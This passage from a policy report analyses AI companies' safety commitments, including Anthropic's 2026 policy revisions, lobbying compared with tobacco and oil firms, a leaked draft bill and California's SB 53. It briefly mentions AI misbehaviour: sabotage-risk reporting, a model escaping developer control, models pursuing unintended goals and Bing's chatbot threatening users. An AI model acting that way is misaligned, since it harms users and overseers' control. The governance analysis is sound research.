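Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If temporary measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

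Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are now industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't make a model safe enough | It stops training or deploying such models until it can | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched |
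| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | Security must be able to stop theft by hostile states | Anthropic pursues security research and closer monitoring, and recommends state-proof security for the industry |
| A rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must then press the US government to act | The stricter requirements are recommendations from the start |
| Telling the public about risks | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it deploys a model | The same kind of information in a full risk report every three to six months, plus published safety goals |

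Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the federal government has been slow to regulate. It also says that some of the planned security may be impossible for a company to achieve alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

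These are serious reasons, but Anthropic gave up the promise before it had ever required the company to pause. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it didn't avoid the work. But when a company removes a rule just as it may be about to apply, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one.

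Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025, the month it first put its stronger security standard into effect. The company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, nevertheless take a fairly positive view of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though they disliked it at first. They point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, and that its risk reports also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. They think it is better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that the company won't follow. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing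 so could trigger a very expensive pause.

They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stops work gives a much stronger warning than one that publishes a report on the danger and carries on. They hope other developers will copy the risk reports and published goals, but worry that some may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

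### Changes at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from their promises to pause, with Google DeepMind effectively voiding the commitments in its earlier frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

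xAI had less to weaken. The reviewers found nothing in its framework that connects a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. A company with thresholds but no such rule could measure a dangerous ability accurately, publish the result, and release the model anyway without departing from its policy.

Some revisions made the promises stronger. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and the use of models inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that Anthropic already consulted on changes to the policy. The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

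This is an improvement, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to arrange an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the public report left out important information. But the trust's new power depends on the same policy that Anthropic rewrote in February.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics and defenders of the February revision mostly agree on what changed but disagree about whether the old policy was a promise.

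In an online argument about the original policy, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz, who collects these exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, although he thinks it was right to admit this openly and in advance. He argues that some of those people had supported the company or excused its part in the AI race because of what it seemed to have promised.

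The defence also has a basis in the text, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would propose a change, the board would approve it after consulting the trust, and the company would publish it before it took effect. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. After the revision, Hubinger maintained that he had only ever meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

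Both sides can claim to be right because the policy used the word "commitment" without specifying how long a commitment lasted. Anthropic broke its commitment in February if the policy meant that it would pause when the time came, but not if pausing was the rule only until the board changed it, since Anthropic followed the procedure for doing so. A requirement of, for example, a year's notice before any weakening would have settled the matter.

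The critics have the better case about how Anthropic presented the policy. Senior employees described it as a restraint, but a promise doesn't restrain a company that can cancel it just before it applies. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding. The footnote is only a partial defence, because the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and Anthropic broadened it in 2024.

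The dispute over a more precise promise was much shorter. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The breach was trivial, but outsiders could understand it immediately because the deadline was clear. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" may never have to report a breach.

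### Which conditions for success do AI commitments meet?

AI commitments meet few of the conditions under which voluntary programmes have worked in other industries. The best-supported condition is a credible threat of regulation. The threat of US federal regulation was fairly weak when Anthropic revised its policy, and the company cited the political climate as one reason for the change. By then, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks. These requirements make it harder for a developer to have no framework, but they don't stop it from writing a lenient one.

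Measurable targets are also scarce. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, and Wang and colleagues thought some of the White House commitments were too vague to judge consistently. This is partly because the science of testing is immature, and Anthropic can't set a precise limit on an ability it can't measure precisely. But companies could set exact terms for other things, such as how long outsiders get to test a model before release.

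Developers benefit from keeping some of these promises, such as the one to protect their models from theft. They have the least self-interest in preventing dangers like a biological attack, which would mostly hurt other people.

Some outside checks on AI developers cover procedures rather than results. Anthropic commissions a yearly third-party review of whether it has followed its policy, and states that the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's auditors in the chemical industry also checked procedures, and researchers found no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without judging whether the risk was acceptable. The White House and Seoul commitments have no penalties apart from damage to a company's reputation.

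Competition also makes developers unwilling to hold back alone. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development if their main competitors did the same under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that they did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

A conditional promise can be useful. Five companies that would each refuse to be the first to accept a limit might all accept it if each promise depended on the other four doing the same. But each company has to know what the others are doing. Anthropic has made conditional promises about matching its competitors' safety measures, but it warns that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether the conditions apply.

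## Do AI developers lobby like tobacco and oil companies, or do they want regulation?

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for regulation. A developer that won't hold back alone can ask for a law that makes everyone hold back. But researchers who study how AI companies influence policy find these companies using many of the methods that tobacco and oil companies used. A company can do both, by asking for a law in public and then trying to weaken its text.

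### Studies that find the same methods

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for these methods in news coverage. It lists 27 ways companies bring about regulatory capture, drawing partly on earlier work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. The list includes lobbying, hiring former officials, paying for research, retaliating against whistleblowers and disregarding existing laws.

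The team applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles, agreed on at least one method for another 44, and had no match for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on.

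The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 of the 75 Reuters stories contained none. Most were either attempts to shape public debate or violations and self-serving readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Reporters evidently often describe AI companies doing things on the list. This is weaker evidence that they resemble tobacco companies in particular, because the list came partly from research on tobacco and is very broad. For instance, it defines lobbying as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions, so a company that asked for a stricter law could count as lobbying. The study covers Apple and Amazon as well as developers such as OpenAI.

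News coverage can't show how common a practice is. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. That gap probably reflects how the articles were chosen more than how much companies lobbied. Reporters rarely see private meetings, and a company that obeys a privacy law doesn't make the news. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of these methods changed a law.

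In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's research council. They looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding they could determine, 52% had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. For professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58% (19 of 33), or 97% when they also counted student funding and past jobs.

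In their data, the figure for professors working on AI in general is also 58%. The companies therefore seem to have funded the whole field rather than singling out the people most likely to criticise them.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding can distort research even if the companies don't intend it to, because a professor who needs a grant has a reason to choose questions the funder likes. They don't claim that the companies intended to influence academics, and no lawsuit has made the companies' files on this funding public, as lawsuits did for tobacco. They also call the comparison with tobacco polarising and imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Their data cover publications only up to April 2020, before Anthropic existed.

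*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints three unsigned quotations and asks readers to guess which concern AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change, and one from members of Congress who wrote to Governor Newsom in 2024 about California's AI bill. All three say that the evidence doesn't yet justify acting, and they are hard to tell apart.

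They mainly argue that demanding evidence first can make evidence harder to get, because companies choose what to disclose when no rule requires disclosure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Casper and colleagues also examined a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, whom Newsom chose to help lead California's study. Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence has the same motive. The California report accepted history and modelling as evidence, which is close to what they wanted.

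A call for more evidence can be reasonable or evasive, depending on what is already known. The Surgeon General's report on smoking had come out by 1965, so calling for more evidence then was a way to ignore what scientists had found. In 2024 there was little direct evidence about the gravest risks of AI, so it made sense to ask for some. The comparison with tobacco is fairest when the people asking for evidence also oppose rules that would produce it.

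### Lobbying and election spending

The companies' lobbying budgets show how much access they are buying but not what they ask for. In 2025 Meta disclosed about $26 million in federal lobbying on all issues, including AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million.

It is easier to tell which side election spending supports. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports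 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, although Anthropic was only one donor. These are early sums and don't show what each side had spent by election day. But AI companies and their leaders were paying for opposite campaigns, so it is misleading to describe the industry as lobbying for one thing.

### What AI companies' leaders asked for in 2026

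By July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers had each published a plan for regulation. Amodei's essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as slow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three leaders wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have the final say.

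| Leader | Existing body he took as a model | How the new body would work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from its first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers | Industry would fund a standards body under federal supervision. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model |
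| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

The timing of these plans is consistent with an attempt to forestall less favorable regulation as well as with real alarm. During the five weeks when they appeared, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies that face improvised restrictions have a good commercial reason to prefer an agency with predictable rules.

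The leaders later went further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei had proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic promised to do the first on its own.

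On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still opposes stopping development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

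That wait would stretch a four-month development cycle to six or seven months if the company could otherwise start using each model for this purpose immediately. A developer not subject to the law could still finish in four months, which is one reason Amodei wants coordination with China.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies adopt common limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove their safeguards before passing each one. They warned that AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. Brockman has called for strict limits on AI while funding a super PAC that campaigns against state AI laws. These positions would be consistent if he wants one national or international rule instead of fifty state ones, but until that rule exists, blocking state laws leaves fewer rules.

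### Earlier companies that asked for regulation

Like AI developers, a tobacco company, an oil company and the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals have all asked for regulation. VandeHei and Allen, however, contrast the AI developers' requests with the behaviour of most businesses, which have fought limits on competition throughout the history of capitalism.

Philip Morris began to support Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation of tobacco around 2000, after it and other companies had fought the agency in court. McDaniel and Malone (2005) studied the company's internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and found that its support was part of an effort to repair a bad public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. Philip Morris also hoped that regulation would help it in lawsuits,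 where a company that follows federal rules can present itself as a responsible maker of a risky product that informed adults choose to use.

Congress gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco in 2009, with the support of Philip Morris's parent company and major health charities. Rival companies called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the market leader. The law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine. But it let the agency set standards for cigarettes and made companies disclose their ingredients, which no voluntary code had achieved.

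ExxonMobil's request cost it much less. The company endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, when Congress was considering a different policy, a cap on emissions with tradable permits. In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, released a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that a carbon tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the comments didn't represent the company's position. One lobbyist's opinion doesn't prove what the company intended, but Congress had not passed a carbon tax in the twelve years since the endorsement, so supporting one had cost ExxonMobil almost nothing.

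DuPont's change of position had a much better result. The company was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer, but then spent years opposing further controls. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed one in the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone loss was more widespread than expected, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. Governments later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

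DuPont had commercial motives too. It expected the United States to restrict CFCs and didn't want foreign competitors to remain free to make them. It was also developing substitutes to sell. Its motives were probably not much purer than Philip Morris's, but the Montreal Protocol set quantity limits and dates, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and allowed governments to tighten the limits as the science improved.

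Tobacco and oil companies have also asked for regulation, so asking for it doesn't set AI developers apart. A rule can still be useful when the companies supporting it have selfish motives. Like DuPont, AI developers want to bind their competitors, but they have no safer substitute to sell, so strict limits would cost them more. The text of the laws they support is more revealing than their general requests for regulation, because it shows what the government could stop, whether it could tighten the rules later, and which existing laws would no longer apply.

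### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

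To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. A few months earlier, Amodei had asked for an agency that could block a release immediately.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why this power would be hard to use. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

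The word "imminent" could matter even more. If evaluators estimated a 1% chance that a model would help someone kill a million people within five years, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, far above the threshold of 50. But the company's lawyers could argue that the event isn't imminent, because it has a 99% chance of not happening and no particular date.

The draft would require outside evaluators to examine companies and their models, and to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Evaluators would have to register, but they could certify themselves. The companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, though a company could still replace an evaluator the next year for failing its model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

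Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as those of California and New York, but leave child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It set no standards for evaluators and gave the Commerce Department no power to set any later. If the draft became law and proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it. The cigarette label law of 1965 also combined a weak federal requirement with a ban on stronger state ones.

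Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. A bill written purely to protect Anthropic would probably have left out these important subjects.

Anthropic first defended the draft. Its spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer and more conciliatory reply, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints. Cimino made these points:

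- The draft turned proposals that Anthropic had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices, and didn't include everything the company wanted.
- Congress should override state law only with a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would rewrite the preemption section to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.
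- The power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse. But the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".
- The thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

The reply on preemption is welcome, though it is also an admission that the draft didn't match Anthropic's stated position. The reply on thresholds is less convincing. California uses similar numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for and report, but they are far more restrictive as a test for whether a government may stop a dangerous model, especially since the risk must also be imminent.

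The fear of abuse deserves more sympathy. A government that can halt any model overnight could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz also takes this danger seriously, but would let the government block a model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. That seems a better balance when the harm would be irreversible. A company whose model is wrongly blocked loses some weeks of sales, but if the government has to wait those weeks for a court's decision, it may be too late to stop a catastrophe.

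Amodei's November essay revived the idea of letting the government block training and releases. The essay is an early outline, though, and the October draft showed how much such a power can shrink when it is written into a bill.

### Whose interests would the new rules serve?

Some critics object to the AI industry's warnings of future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that these warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the companies can control what they have built. He contrasts this tactic with that of tobacco companies, which asked for more research into a harm that was already happening. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI's risks didn't mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the industry's warning of extinction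 and praised America's voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The order of events doesn't establish that the warnings caused the retreat. Language models improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials their own reason to add to the list of risks. Kayser-Bril also observes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in a March 2023 letter kept to it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hadn't signed the letter. His point about limited attention is more persuasive. The blocking power in Anthropic's draft covers only catastrophes, and a legislature that spends a session on the draft has less time for harms that people already suffer. The draft did, however, leave state civil rights laws in place.

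Law professor Zephyr Teachout worries that new AI rules would replace existing laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies want a special regulator, freedom from state laws, and immunity from the antitrust laws that forbid competitors to collude. Internet companies won a similar exemption thirty years ago, when Congress shielded them from much ordinary liability. Teachout would strengthen existing laws and also add new safety rules. Many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs are harder for an industry to capture than one federal agency, and failure-to-warn lawsuits have forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

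This is a good argument against preemption and immunity. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft preserves liability under state common law, which would partly address it. But liability alone isn't enough, because a company can lose only what it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to worry about only a fifth of the harm. Teachout also expects investors to avoid a company that discloses a risk of destroying civilisation, but they have continued to fund companies whose chief executives talk about that risk.

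David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, according to VandeHei and Allen. This charge usually means that large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Axios noted in July that the leading developers already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

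How much this matters depends on whom a law covers. The leaders' July plans were aimed at the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which few start-ups can afford to train. The risk of capture is greater if a law also covers less powerful models, or if the industry funds and staffs the body that sets the standards, as it might under Hassabis's plan.

Sacks and the critics of the October draft both accuse Anthropic of acting in its own interest, but for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks its plan would burden the company's rivals, while Calvin thought the October draft would barely restrain Anthropic. The two charges concern different documents, so both could be right.

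### Are the requests sincere?

Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that his concern about AI's risks predates Anthropic. He worked on a paper about those risks in 2016, years before he co-founded the company. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its mission. He describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safer practice and wins recruits and customers because of it, which pushes competitors to copy it.

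Some of Anthropic's actions support him. It has begun working with evaluators inside the company before any law requires it. ExxonMobil's endorsement of a carbon tax involved no such early action. The wait he proposes before using a new model would also slow Anthropic's own research. And a developer can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone.

The timing of the requests can support either view. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, so a company that only wanted to avoid rules could have kept quiet. But a company also risks little by asking for a law that nobody is about to pass, as ExxonMobil found.

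Amodei published his legislative outline about five weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push through an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". If the new Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act or a stricter bill, each company will have to decide which clauses to support and which to ask legislators to remove.

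## How did promises become obligations, and which duties now bind AI developers?

The federal laws of 1965 and 1970 required American tobacco companies to print a warning and stop broadcast advertising, but did not make them disclose their internal files or regulate the cigarette itself. Those changes came only after leaked papers, state lawsuits, a settlement, a fraud trial and a new law. AI developers came under binding rules much sooner, though those rules mostly cover what a company publishes and reports.

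### From leaked papers to the 1998 settlement

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were quoting documents that a paralegal had copied from the files of Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The leak was limited to what one person had managed to take from one company, but lawsuits produced tens of millions of pages because courts can order companies to hand over their files.

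Individual smokers had been suing tobacco companies since the 1950s, and the companies almost always won by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke. The essay *Taming Tobacco* recounts how the states got around this defence by suing for the money they had spent on treating sick smokers. The defence didn't fit these claims because the smokers, not the states, had made that choice. Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit in 1994. It and three other states settled separately, and the remaining 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers in 1998.

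The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, restrict marketing to minors, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and disband the organisations they had used to spread doubt about the harms of smoking. They also had to put documents from the lawsuits online, which is why historians can quote so many of them. Some of the marketing limits resembled the industry's 1964 advertising code, but a state could now take a company to court for breaking them, and the companies couldn't quietly abolish the agreement as they had the code's enforcement.

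As a side effect, the agreement gave the states a financial interest in continued smoking, because the payments they receive depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell. The companies also raised their prices to cover the cost, so smokers paid much of it, although higher prices do persuade some people to quit.

### A fraud judgment and a regulator

The companies had settled without a court ruling on whether they had lied. The federal government got that ruling in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler found after a trial that the largest companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public. An appeals court had already barred the government from taking their past profits, so Kessler's remedies mainly concerned what the companies told people. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. Their appeals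 delayed the corrections until 2017.

The 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA added a permanent regulator with power over the product. Companies now need the FDA's authorisation before they sell most new tobacco products, whereas a court can act only when somebody sues over something a company has already done.

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, after comparing hundreds of London hospital patients who had the disease with people who did not. The United States first required warning labels on cigarettes 16 years later. Tobacco companies reached their settlement with the states after 48 years, and the federal government gained the power to regulate cigarettes after 59.

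The settlement's effect on smoking is hard to separate from other influences. According to US government surveys, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and under 12% in 2022. The rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, so the settlement didn't start the decline. It may have helped sustain it, since further reductions are harder to achieve when fewer people smoke and those who still do are probably more addicted. *Taming Tobacco* argues that lawsuits, regulation, journalism and health campaigns worked only in combination, which fits these figures.

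Companies can use the courts too. After Australia passed a law in 2011 requiring plain cigarette packets, tobacco companies challenged it in the country's High Court and lost. Philip Morris had also routed its Australian business through Hong Kong to sue under an investment treaty. A tribunal dismissed that case in 2015, three years after the law took effect. A government can therefore spend years in court defending a binding rule.

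### The climate lawsuits

Dozens of American states, cities and counties have brought similar suits against oil companies since 2017. Most allege that the companies deceived the public about climate change and should help pay for the damage. These suits have achieved far less than the tobacco suits did. The two sides spent years arguing over whether state or federal courts should hear the cases, and by the end of 2025 none had produced a comparable settlement. New York's attorney general lost a 2019 trial against ExxonMobil on the narrower claim that the company had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs.

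In 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal in a case from Boulder, Colorado. They argue that federal law blocks such claims. If they win, most of the suits will probably end before a jury considers what the companies knew.

The oil cases are harder than the tobacco cases, regardless of the companies' honesty, because the harm is harder to attribute. A smoker with lung cancer smoked particular brands, but a flooded town can't trace the water to one company's oil. Customers all over the world burned that oil, often with their governments' encouragement. Some harms from AI can be traced to particular products, as the smoker's cancer can, while others are as hard to attribute as the flood.

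### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework. The law grew out of the governor's "trust but verify" report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability backed by monitoring and enforcement. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks a best practice, but added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

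The text of the law, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must:

- Publish a framework, and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.
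- Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
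- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

The last duty does the most to address what went wrong with tobacco. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A rule like this might have spared the executives who signed the Frank Statement in 1954, some of whom believed it, but it would have been much harder on those who still denied the danger after their own chemists had called the evidence overwhelming.

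Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of a year's sales. The bad publicity and the cost of an investigation would probably matter more.

If a developer's framework promises a test for biological weapons risks before every release and the developer skips it, the developer violates SB 53, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have faced only criticism. But the developer can skip the test legally if it first makes the test optional in its framework and publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent the change.

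Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law sets no minimum. A company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a framework is unlikely because it would alarm customers and legislators, but a vague one is quite possible. A company that promises little is also less likely to break the law, which gives companies a slight incentive to promise less.

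Defenders see the lack of fixed standards as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, argues that the law's purpose is to produce evidence for better rules later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the original California study and contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. His move shows that regulators and companies draw their experts from the same small group, though it doesn't make the report's argument wrong.

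The evidence is useful only if someone studies it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies must file the quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, so the summaries could become a formality that buries signs of real danger.

### Which employees can speak up

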